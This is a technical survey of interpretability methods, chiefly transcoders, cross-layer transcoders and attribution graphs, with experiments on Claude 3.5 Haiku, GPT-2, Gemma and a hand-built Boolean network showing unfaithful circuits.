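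### Training for sparse connections

Neither SAEs nor transcoders are trained to have few connections between features. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares a feature that depends on 32,000 others to a computer function with 32,000 arguments, which nobody could follow even if every argument had a clear name.

Their method trains two SAEs together, one on an MLP's input and one on its output. Besides the two reconstruction errors, the loss includes the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the Jacobian, the table of how much a small change in each input feature changes each output feature. This penalty pushes most entries towards zero. With dictionaries of 32,000 features, the full table would have about a billion entries per token, but only 32 features are active on each side, so at most 1,024 entries matter. Training the pair takes about twice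 as long as training one ordinary SAE.

On Pythia models, this greatly reduced the number of strong connections, with reconstruction almost as good. The connections were also sparser in trained networks than in networks with random weights, which suggests that the method finds something produced by training.

A Jacobian measures only small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also tested large ones by lowering an input feature's activation by 1 when its typical value was 2.5. For 97.7% of feature pairs, the Jacobian predicted the size of the resulting change almost exactly. So these connections are nearly linear on a given token, but their strength can still differ between tokens, whereas a transcoder's virtual weight is the same for every token. The method also covers only one MLP layer at a time, and its loss does not keep connections sparse between one layer's output features and the next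 layer's input features.

### Fixed connections in the wrong model

A virtual weight is calculated from two transcoders, so it describes the language model only if those transcoders compute their outputs the same way as the MLPs they replace. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that they often compute their outputs differently.

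Some transcoder features nearly duplicate a single neuron: their encoders and decoders are almost the same as the neuron's. In late layers these features account for roughly half of all feature activity, and in the largest Gemma model for more than 80%. The remaining features were less stable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder twice from different random starts, most features had no close match in the other run, and most of the features that did have a match were near-copies of neurons.

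They also compared each transcoder's Jacobian with the original MLP's, using a score where 1 means the two Jacobians are proportional. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, and so did its neuron copies alone. The other features alone scored about 0.05.

Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a single matrix to correct their combined output. This preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though it reproduced the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what a transcoder reproduces therefore makes little difference to later layers, as was true of many directions in the bilinear house-number network. The result also complicates the earlier finding that circuits can be described more briefly with transcoders than with neurons.

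Transcoders still have an advantage for very specific concepts. Across 1,500 common two-word phrases, the example that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature for each phrase contained that phrase 76% of the time, compared with almost never for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents these phrases as separate features.

### Long chains and missing links

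Even accurate transcoders give awkward explanations when each is fitted to only its own layer. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes software for cross-layer transcoders, starts from the intuition that features persist across layers while changing along the way. If five successive MLPs all strengthen the same direction, each MLP's transcoder needs its own copy of the feature. Every copy feeds all the later ones, so there are 10 connections between copies and 8 routes from the first copy to the last. With a copy in all 12 layers of GPT-2 small, what a person would call one feature has 66 connections and 1,024 routes.

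Longer chains are also more likely to be missing a step. If one transcoder lacks a feature for an intermediate step, that step's effect ends up in the error term. Ge and colleagues treat these errors as unexplained inputs and remove them before looking for a circuit, so a backward search cannot continue past them. If each transcoder had an independent 90% chance of containing the feature it needs, a ten-step chain would be complete about 35% of the time.

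### Replacing every layer at once

Dunefsky and colleagues measured accuracy by replacing one MLP at a time with a transcoder, so the other layers added no transcoder errors of their own. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), even one transcoder raised the loss of Pythia 160M to that of a version trained on a quarter of the data.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) measured how the errors combine. The researchers used a four-layer language model with a loss of 2.71 and trained a transcoder for each MLP separately, this time to preserve the model's final predictions. Replacing one MLP raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 on average. Replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99, somewhat more than the sum of the four separate increases, 0.52 to 0.76. Each transcoder had been trained on clean inputs but now received inputs that the others had distorted.

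Training the transcoders together, so that each one's inputs include the errors of those before it, reduced the increase in loss to as little as 0.32. But when these transcoders received clean inputs from the original model, the loss rose by 1.6 to 2.2. A faithful copy of an MLP would do well on clean inputs. These transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors, so the joined model made better predictions through steps that the original doesn't use.

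Full replacement works better in some settings. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a 0.6-billion-parameter model with transcoders in place produced the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time, on a small set of prompts for one kind of task. In *DifFRACT* (2026), an image generator with all 32 of its MLPs replaced still made recognisably the same pictures. The match is much weaker on varied text. Barez and colleagues report that even with cross-layer transcoders, a fully replaced model matches the original's top prediction on only about half of prompts.

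## Claude 3.5 Haiku: cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

When every MLP layer needs its own copy of a feature, the copies form long chains that can break at any link. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by letting a single feature write to many layers. They worked at Anthropic with a small 18-layer research model called 18L and with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company released in 2024. Most of their accuracy measurements come from 18L and don't directly show how well the method works on Haiku.

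### One feature that writes to many layers

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a set of features at each layer. They read the residual stream x(l) at that layer, as ordinary transcoder features do:

a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l)).

JumpReLU leaves numbers above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The difference from an ordinary transcoder is in the output. A CLT rebuilds the output of the MLP in layer *l* from the features at that layer and at all earlier ones:

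ŷ(l) = W_dec(1→l) a(1) + W_dec(2→l) a(2) + … + W_dec(l→l) a(l).

Each feature therefore has one encoder, but a separate decoder for its own layer and each later one. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty λ Σ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ), where aᵢ is the activation of feature *i* and ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

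A single CLT feature with five decoders can replace a chain of five copies. In many language models, the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. Each layer normalises the stream before reading it, so older information fades unless later layers keep strengthening the same direction. Ameisen and colleagues saw the same growth in 18L.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs L(L + 1)/2 decoder matrices for a model with L layers, while separate transcoders need only L. For 18L, which has 17 MLP layers, a CLT needs 153 decoders instead of 17. For a model with 100 layers, it needs 5,050 instead of 100. The number grows quadratically, which is far slower than exponential growth but still takes a lot of memory and compute. *CLT-Forge* describes a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The CLT has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, and its decoders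 alone hold about 18 billion parameters. Training it took 17 hours on eight H100 processors, and the stored activations used for training would have filled about 20 terabytes without compression.

A CLT needs fewer features than separate transcoders to reach a given level of performance, which makes up for the extra decoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, CLTs did better than separate transcoders on some measures and about as well on others. They estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 processor-hours.

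### Exact on one prompt

The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for 18L has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token, and an error of 21.7%. Adding features reduced the error for both models, but the error of Haiku's largest CLT is still about twice that of 18L's.

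Swapping every MLP for the CLT's reconstruction gives a replacement model. The replacement model for 18L produced the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test is hard because Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that 18L gets right with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easy tokens. Errors also compound most freely in this test, because each layer's errors distort the inputs to later layers.

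To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues remove those errors. They freeze the attention patterns, as earlier methods did, and also the normalisation denominators. At each token and layer, they add back whatever the CLT missed. If an MLP wrote 5.0 along some direction and the features supply 4.2, a constant error term supplies the other 0.8. They call the result a local replacement model.

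The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it does so by construction and would even with a terrible CLT. To judge the replacement model, we need to know how much of the computation the error terms account for, and whether the features would still behave like the original model if something changed. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it.

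### From features to a graph

An attribution graph has a node for each token of the prompt, each active feature, each error term and each likely next token. The strength of the edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is

a(s) × Σₗ dₛ(l)ᵀ Jₗ eₜ,

where a(s) is the activation of *s*, dₛ(l) is its decoder for layer *l*, and eₜ is the encoder of *t*. The sum runs over the layers that *s* writes to before *t* reads. The matrix Jₗ carries a vector from layer *l* to the layer and token where *t* reads, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Everything between the two features is now linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its activity before the threshold.

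Jₗ is a sum over every chain of attention heads between the two places, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. One backward pass through the model, the operation that training uses to compute gradients, gives the strengths of all the edges into a given node without listing the chains. The total computation is therefore proportional to the number of active features.

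Edges represent only direct effects, but most features affect the output through other features. To measure these indirect effects, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, then scale the edges into each node so that they add up to one. In the small graph below, two features lie between one token and the output.

| Node | Share from the token | Share from feature F | Share from feature G | Share from errors |
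|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature F | 0.8 | – | – | 0.2 |
| Feature G | 0.3 | 0.5 | – | 0.2 |
| Output | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The token reaches the output by three paths. The path through F and then G has strength 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, the path through G alone has 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the path through F alone has 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. These add up to 0.58, and the remaining 0.42 starts at error nodes.

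If A is the matrix of these shares, then A² contains the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ the total for three-step paths, and so on. The total over all lengths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. A graph with 100 features in each of ten layers has 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ paths that visit every layer, but A has only a thousand rows and columns, and a computer can invert it in well under a second. This is the most effective answer so far to the multiplication of paths, which defeated the attempt to write out even a two-layer transformer in full.

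B gives totals, so it ranks features by importance without showing the paths that make them important. Taking absolute values also hides cancellation. If one feature adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 4, they get shares of 5/9 and 4/9 although the net effect is 1. A larger limit is that every number in A belongs to one prompt. Changing a word can change which features are active, where the heads attend and what the error terms contain, so the whole calculation has to be redone.

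### What is left to read

With 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt in Haiku gives nearly 5,000 feature nodes and several million possible edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by keeping the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. They report the graph's size at four pruning settings for a prompt that asks 18L to finish the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group". Completeness is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph, excluding errors.

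| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph of 55 nodes is readable, but many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then group related features by hand and draw a diagram of the groups. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping methods, but none was good enough. They didn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagrams account for, partly because the diagrams deliberately omit dull but necessary features such as "this is a math problem".

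Given the similar prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", 18L outputs "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the right letter in the right position, and these activate features that promote "DAG". Suppressing the features for one word weakened the features for its letter, as the graph predicts. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly through its effect on attention, which the graph treats as fixed.

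### Why shorter chains help

Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with separate per-layer transcoders on 18L, using 10 million features for each. CLTs gave shorter paths and better scores across ordinary text prompts. The figures below come from two example graphs they chose to illustrate the difference, one for an analogy about capital cities and one for a sentence about patent examiners.

| Measure | Example | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
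|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | Capital cities | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | Patent examiners | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | Patent examiners | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The completeness score measures each step separately, while the replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. In the small graph above, every node gets 80% of its input from tokens and features, so completeness is 0.80, but the replacement score is only 0.58.

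This explains how two methods can have almost equal completeness scores but very different replacement scores. If a fixed share of each step comes from errors, the traceable part shrinks with every step. Raising each method's completeness score to the power of its path length gives 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 for CLTs and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for the other method, both close to the real replacement scores. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the close match is partly luck. But it suggests that CLTs score higher on replacement mainly because their paths have fewer steps, and only slightly because each step is more accurate.

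*CLT-Forge* reports higher scores for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95, though on different prompts. It also reports that training directly for a high replacement score gave unstable, noisy results.

Merging layers also has a drawback. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the CLT collapses into features at the first layer. The per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly reinforcing each other, which the CLT's graph omits. If 18L really works as the per-layer graph shows, the CLT's shorter path is easier to read because it skips intermediate steps.

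### Errors that grow from layer to layer

The scores above measure how much of a graph runs through features, but not whether the original model uses those features in the same way as the local replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this in 18L by making the same change to both models and comparing the results at each later layer. They changed one token's vector at a time by altering an earlier feature, pushing along the direction that some feature reads, or pushing in a random direction. They kept attention patterns frozen in both models.

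One layer later, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The responses then diverged, gradually in direction and much faster in size. Ameisen and colleagues describe the effect on size as potentially "catastrophically detrimental". They suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause, because the original model divides by a larger number when a change makes its vectors longer, while the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number.

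The error terms guarantee that the replacement model matches the underlying model at every layer on the original prompt, but the match starts to fail as soon as anything changes, and it gets worse the further the change travels. This is the most worrying result in the paper for a method meant to explain deep networks. Larger CLTs reconstruct the MLPs more accurately, but they were slightly less faithful to the direction of a change's effects and worse on their magnitude. Per-layer transcoders were about as faithful in direction as CLTs, and in the largest ones errors built up only slightly faster over several layers, so the CLT's shorter paths do little to limit that buildup here.

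Other tests gave better results. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph assigns, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They also confirmed most of the mechanisms in their case studies by suppressing groups of features and checking that the expected groups weakened.

These successes are slightly weaker evidence than they seem. When attention is frozen, suppressing a feature almost has to weaken the features it connects to directly, because the edges between them were computed from the same weights. Only the effects two or more steps away are a real test. In the case studies, the researchers typically suppressed several features together and picked the range of layers with the largest effect. They often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its original value before the output changed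 much, although setting it to zero should have been enough. In the "DAG" example, reversing the only feature in the group that promotes "A" as the second letter had a minor effect, which became clear only at five times that strength. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation "very coarse" and say that their graphs make much finer predictions than it can check.

### Adding two-digit numbers

An attribution graph for one prompt doesn't show what the model does on another. The study of addition in Haiku goes furthest beyond single prompts, because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and Ameisen and colleagues could run them all. For each feature, they drew a 100-by-100 grid showing its activity on every sum. Within this domain, the grid fully describes when the feature is active, so nobody has to guess its meaning from sample texts. Working from sample texts alone, they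 had thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, when it actually detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

For 36 + 59, the graph has separate pathways for the last digit and for the rough size of the answer:

1. Early features at the equals sign respond to properties of one number, such as "ends in 6" or "is about 30".
2. Lookup features respond to combinations. One responds when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9, and others respond to pairs of approximate sizes.
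3. Sum features respond to properties of the answer, such as "ends in 5" or "is about 92".
4. Later features combine the last digit with the rough size to get 95.

The lookup step is there because a single feature can't recognise a sum directly. A feature adds up its inputs before applying its threshold. If f(x, y) is that total for the sum x + y, and each number contributes separately, then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

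A feature for "the sum is 5" must respond to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If it adds a contribution from each number and responds when the total is above a threshold, both of those totals must be above it. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them is above the threshold too, and the feature wrongly responds to it. The model therefore has to recognise particular combinations first and pool them in a later layer, so in this case at least, a person can understand what the extra layer is for.

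Suppressing the "ends in 6" features shut down the last-digit pathway and left the size pathway mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 instead of the 92 expected by the same logic, so Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading too much into the exact numbers.

The virtual weights between features are the same for every prompt, so they can show how the model adds beyond a single sum. Across the whole CLT, interference makes these weights hard to read, and many of the largest connect features that are never active together. Keeping only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums removed most of this interference, and most of the remaining connections made sense. For instance, features for "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8" both feed features that promote numbers ending in 5. The same filter left 2,931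 features in 18L, which gets 98.6% of the sums right, compared with Haiku's 100%.

This is the closest attribution graphs have come to explaining a whole domain, though two-digit addition is about the most regular task a language model performs. The account covers a stated range of inputs, with an exact description of every feature over that range and connections that hold throughout. It is still not end-to-end. The virtual weights cover only direct connections through the residual stream, so they leave out the attention heads that bring the two numbers to the equals sign. The suppression experiments tested only one sum, and nobody measured how many of the 10,000 answers the features and their connections would get right without the error terms.

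### When the graph misses the point

Induction heads were the main success of the earlier work on attention-only transformers, but attribution graphs explain them less well than the older methods did. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph shows a direct path from the first "Sally" to the prediction. It doesn't show why the model attended to the first "Sally", because the method freezes the attention patterns and takes them as given.

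Attribution graphs fail in the same way on multiple-choice questions. Asked when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answers "B", and the graph traces this to a feature for tokens that follow "(B". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases like this, in which their graphs were "essentially useless".

A third failure comes from the error terms. One prompt, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, asked Haiku for malware, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't be used to trace what triggered the refusal. The CLT's training data contained little text like this. Failing on unusual prompts is a serious weakness for safety work, because those prompts are often the ones that matter.

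The graphs also contain only active features, although a model's output can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are switched off when it recognises a name, and if one of these features is wrongly inactive, the model may invent an answer. Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect it matters, but there are tens of millions to choose from.

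Adding more features doesn't straightforwardly solve these problems. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and the features in larger CLTs were even more specialised. A larger CLT captures more of the computation, but each of its features is less likely to be active on other prompts.

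Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode later replicated and extended the method. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights july 25* (2025) reports that attribution graphs replicate across several models but explain only a minority of prompts.

### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, set out to fill the largest gap. Like Ge and colleagues in GPT-2, they split a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features,

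score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ),

where W_QK is the head's combined query and key matrix, *i* runs over the features at the token that is looking and *j* over those at the token it might attend to. Each vector also has a bias and an error term, which pair up in the same way. Kamath and colleagues call the terms QK attributions. Their number is quadratic. With 200 active features on each side, a single head has 40,000 of them for every pair of tokens, and the researchers read the largest.

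Deciding which heads to examine brought back an exponential problem, because it required separating the chains of heads that connect two transcoder features. An edge between the features sums over all of these chains, which is convenient when they don't need to be separated. With 12 heads per layer and ten layers in between, a chain can pass through any one head or skip the heads at each layer, so there are 13¹⁰ chains, or about 138 billion.

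Kamath and colleagues avoided this by replacing transcoders with sparse autoencoders, one trained on the residual stream at each layer. They drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so each edge passes through at most one head. The number of heads to check then grows in proportion to depth, but the method loses two advantages of the CLT. Paths must again pass through every layer, and the effect of one feature on another through an MLP is no longer linear, so an effect found on one prompt may not hold on others. They had tried two designs that keep a linear structure, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

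The new method showed that the heads that copy "Sally" attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had earlier marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by matching first names with titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". Removing the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of the relevant heads (between 3% and 10% of all heads) made Haiku predict generic aunt names. Haiku's induction heads therefore depend at least partly on meaning, unlike the textbook induction head, which matches tokens regardless of what they mean.

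On the World War II question, the attention heads that carry the "B" respond to "correct answer" features on the 1945 option. Moving those features to another option changed Haiku's answer. It is unclear what activates these features, because error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

The best argument for looking at attention comes from a simple question about bananas. Haiku answers yes when asked whether they are yellow and no when asked whether they are red. In both cases, the features that lead to the answer get strong input from fairly general features on "banana", and those inputs differ too little to explain the opposite answers. But different attention heads carry the inputs. One group attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Swapping yellow for red in the queries of these heads flipped the answer from yes to no. Some of the same heads check whether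 18 + 5 = 23. An ordinary attribution graph adds all the heads together, so it would hide the difference in which heads carry the input.

QK attributions explain attention scores, but the softmax function then weights each token by its score relative to the others. A head may therefore attend to a token only because every other token scored worse, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look for such cases by hand.

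The same query-key feature pairs can hold for more than one prompt. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Haiku 129 two-option questions. Haiku answered them all correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a sentence suggesting a harmful purpose. They found that harm features on the key side interact with a refusal feature on the query side, which lowers attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. This is good evidence that one step recurs across a set of prompts, but it doesn't explain the rest of the computation.

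### The goal and where the work has gone

Ameisen and colleagues describe the "North Star" of circuit research as "globally interpretable units connected by interpretable edges which are globally valid". They write that their own work "falls short by only offering a locally valid attribution graph". The addition study suggests that the goal is reachable in a small domain, but they found the connections between features hard to understand for most of the cross-layer transcoder.

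Some researchers now doubt that the units should come from a trained substitute. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that a model's activity can be described as sparsely with its own MLP neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, and they trace circuits directly on the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues, however, found that both kinds of transcoder clearly beat neurons on their measures. The disagreement may partly arise because Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron activation below a cutoff to zero.

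Cammarata helped to write *Zoom In*, which described a neuron for cats and cars, but now thinks the field misread such examples as superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons in an image model with an improved architecture are easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models, researchers could study the original model directly instead of a substitute that may work differently. They would still have to explain how the neurons combine over many layers.

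Anthropic's interpretability team no longer treats fully understanding models as its main goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team historically focused mainly on a long-term effort to reach that understanding by breaking models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Attribution graphs were a central part of that effort. Over the past year, the team's priorities "have shifted substantially" towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives practical reasons, including that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and that the team has had to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour. The decision is about urgency and is not a judgement that full understanding is impossible.

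The Jacobian lens, a newer tool, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning. The lens needs one linear map per layer, so its size grows only in proportion to depth. It can show that a concept is present at layer 20, but it does not trace which features at layer 19 put it there.

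## A known two-step circuit that a cross-layer transcoder turns into one step

For the Copenhagen prompt, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) gave a shorter graph than separate per-layer transcoders did. We can't tell which graph was right, because nobody knows the language model's true circuit. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, avoided this problem by setting the weights of a tiny network by hand. They therefore knew every step the network takes and could compare those steps with the ones in a CLT trained on it.

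### Four neurons, then one

The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first of the network's two MLP layers has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1. For the other three combinations e is 0. Neuron f covers the opposite case, so e + f is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match. Neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, which gives the answer:

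i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

| a and b | c and d | Number of inputs | e + f + g + h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differ | Differ | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Differ | Match | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Match | Differ | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Match | Match | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition. The second step is also essential, because only the second-layer neuron writes the answer. Setting e to 0 before the second layer reads it changes the answer for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) from 1 to 0.

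### Eight features and an empty layer

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it used eight features in the first layer and none in the second, yet it reconstructed the output of both layers perfectly.

The eight features work as a lookup table. Four of them each activate on a different one of the four inputs for which the answer is true. When one of these four is active, its first decoder writes the intermediate values and its second decoder writes the answer. The other four activate when one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding intermediate values. On average, about two features are active per input.

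One layer is enough because a single threshold can recognise one exact input. For example, ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 for (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15 inputs, and four neurons of this kind compute the whole function in one step. This method is valid, but the network itself uses two steps. The CLT computes the answer directly from a, b, c and d, so setting e to 0 leaves the answer at 1.

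Separate transcoders for each layer recovered both steps correctly. The second layer's transcoder read only e, f, g and h, and was active only when the answer was true. It reconstructed everything perfectly, as the cross-layer transcoder did, so reconstruction error can't distinguish the right account from the wrong one. The replacement and completeness scores can't either, because they penalize reconstruction errors and there are none here.

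Ameisen and colleagues hoped that making a CLT match every layer's output, not just the model's final output, would keep its mechanisms close to the model's. In this network, the CLT matches both layers' outputs but still misses the second step. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the constraint to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every operation, which probably forces them to be the same algorithm. That reasoning works better for per-layer transcoders, which predict each layer's output from the true input to that layer, than for CLTs, which can predict it from the input to a much earlier layer.

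### Why training favours the shortcut

The usual sparsity penalty treats all of a feature's decoders as one long vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the joined vector has length √N, whereas N separate features would have a total length of N. The tanh in the penalty then flattens the cost further. With the activation and the penalty's scaling constant both set to 1, the penalties are:

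| Layers written to | One feature for all of them | One feature for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 3.05 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 12.2 |

Once a feature is active, writing to a second layer adds about 17% to its penalty, while activating another feature doubles the total. Instead of a penalty, some CLTs use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero, however many decoders each feature uses.

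The penalty applies to active features, so it does not discourage a large lookup table. With ten XORs instead of two, the two-step network would need 21 neurons, while a table with one feature for each true input would need 1,024, but only one of those features would be active at a time. The table's size is limited by how many features the CLT has. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may become infeasible on larger problems, which would force a CLT to keep more of the real steps.

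The sparsity penalty can also distort per-layer transcoders. Olah trained transcoders on a one-layer network that takes the absolute value of each number in its input separately. When 5% of the training data was the same input, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, the transcoder developed a feature for exactly that input. The network treats this input like any other, but representing it with one active feature is sparser than using three. Whether such a feature appeared depended on the product of how often the input was repeated and the strength of the penalty.

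### When merging is right

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* that two neighbouring layers can work almost in parallel, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose two layers read the same earlier signal, and the first adds 2 along some direction while the second adds 1. A model with more layers than a computation needs might easily spread one step across layers in this way. Using two features would then describe the same step twice, so a single feature with two decoders is the better description.

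To tell this case from a real sequence, Lange and colleagues recommend cutting the connection between the two layers. Without the first layer's output, the second layer still adds its 1 in the parallel example but adds nothing in the Boolean network. Just removing a neuron doesn't distinguish the two, because it damages the output in both.

They also suggest a quicker test. They count it as clear evidence of a separate intermediate step if the first layer writes in a direction almost perpendicular to the second layer's output. This seems too strong, because the two directions might belong to the same feature, which has rotated between layers. Lindsey and colleagues trained crosscoders on an 18-layer model and found that most features' directions drift substantially from layer to layer. A few features persist through the whole model while their directions change rapidly.

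A feature can write to many layers even if only a few layers drive its activation. *fmxcoders* found that the decoders of standard crosscoders spread evenly across layers, although on average only one or two layers effectively drive each feature's activation.

### Signs of the same thing in language models

In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders with 10,000 features per layer, aiming for 12 to 15 active features in each. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, and very few in the last layers. The per-layer transcoders, also trained jointly, had similar numbers across layers. This rules out the explanation that GPT-2's first layer is harder to describe.

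The comparison on Gemma 2 2B used existing transcoders to build attribution graphs for several dozen prompts. With per-layer transcoders, the share of influence on the prediction grew roughly in line with depth. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the influence came from the first two layers. The two kinds of transcoder came from different projects, so other differences in training may have contributed.

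Both patterns would be expected if CLTs skip steps, but they are indirect evidence. A CLT that correctly merged long chains of repeated features would also shift activity towards the early layers, where the chains begin. The pattern is also weaker in a larger model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of CLT on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base and found the largest number of active features in the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct. However, the last layers had almost no active features, and some early layers had more than their reconstruction difficulty would suggest. One type of CLT had 13.8 active features per token in layer 3 and 0.9 in layer 36.

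In the most detailed example, Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT licence and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". Per-layer transcoders show two groups of late features behind this prediction. One promotes any form of the word "sell", and the other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Together they push the probability of "sell" to almost 100%. On this account, Gemma uses its general grammar even in a memorised text, and memorisation adds a correction.

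The CLT's graph for the same prompt has a feature that promotes "sell" and another that is active at the commas in this particular list. Both connect mainly to features in the first two layers that either identify single tokens or are almost always active. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the present-tense features. Someone who read only this graph would conclude that Gemma looks the word up.

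The present-tense features seem to correspond to something in Gemma. They were active in the expected places on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. Because these features are so general, folding them into a feature for the MIT licence would be hard to defend.

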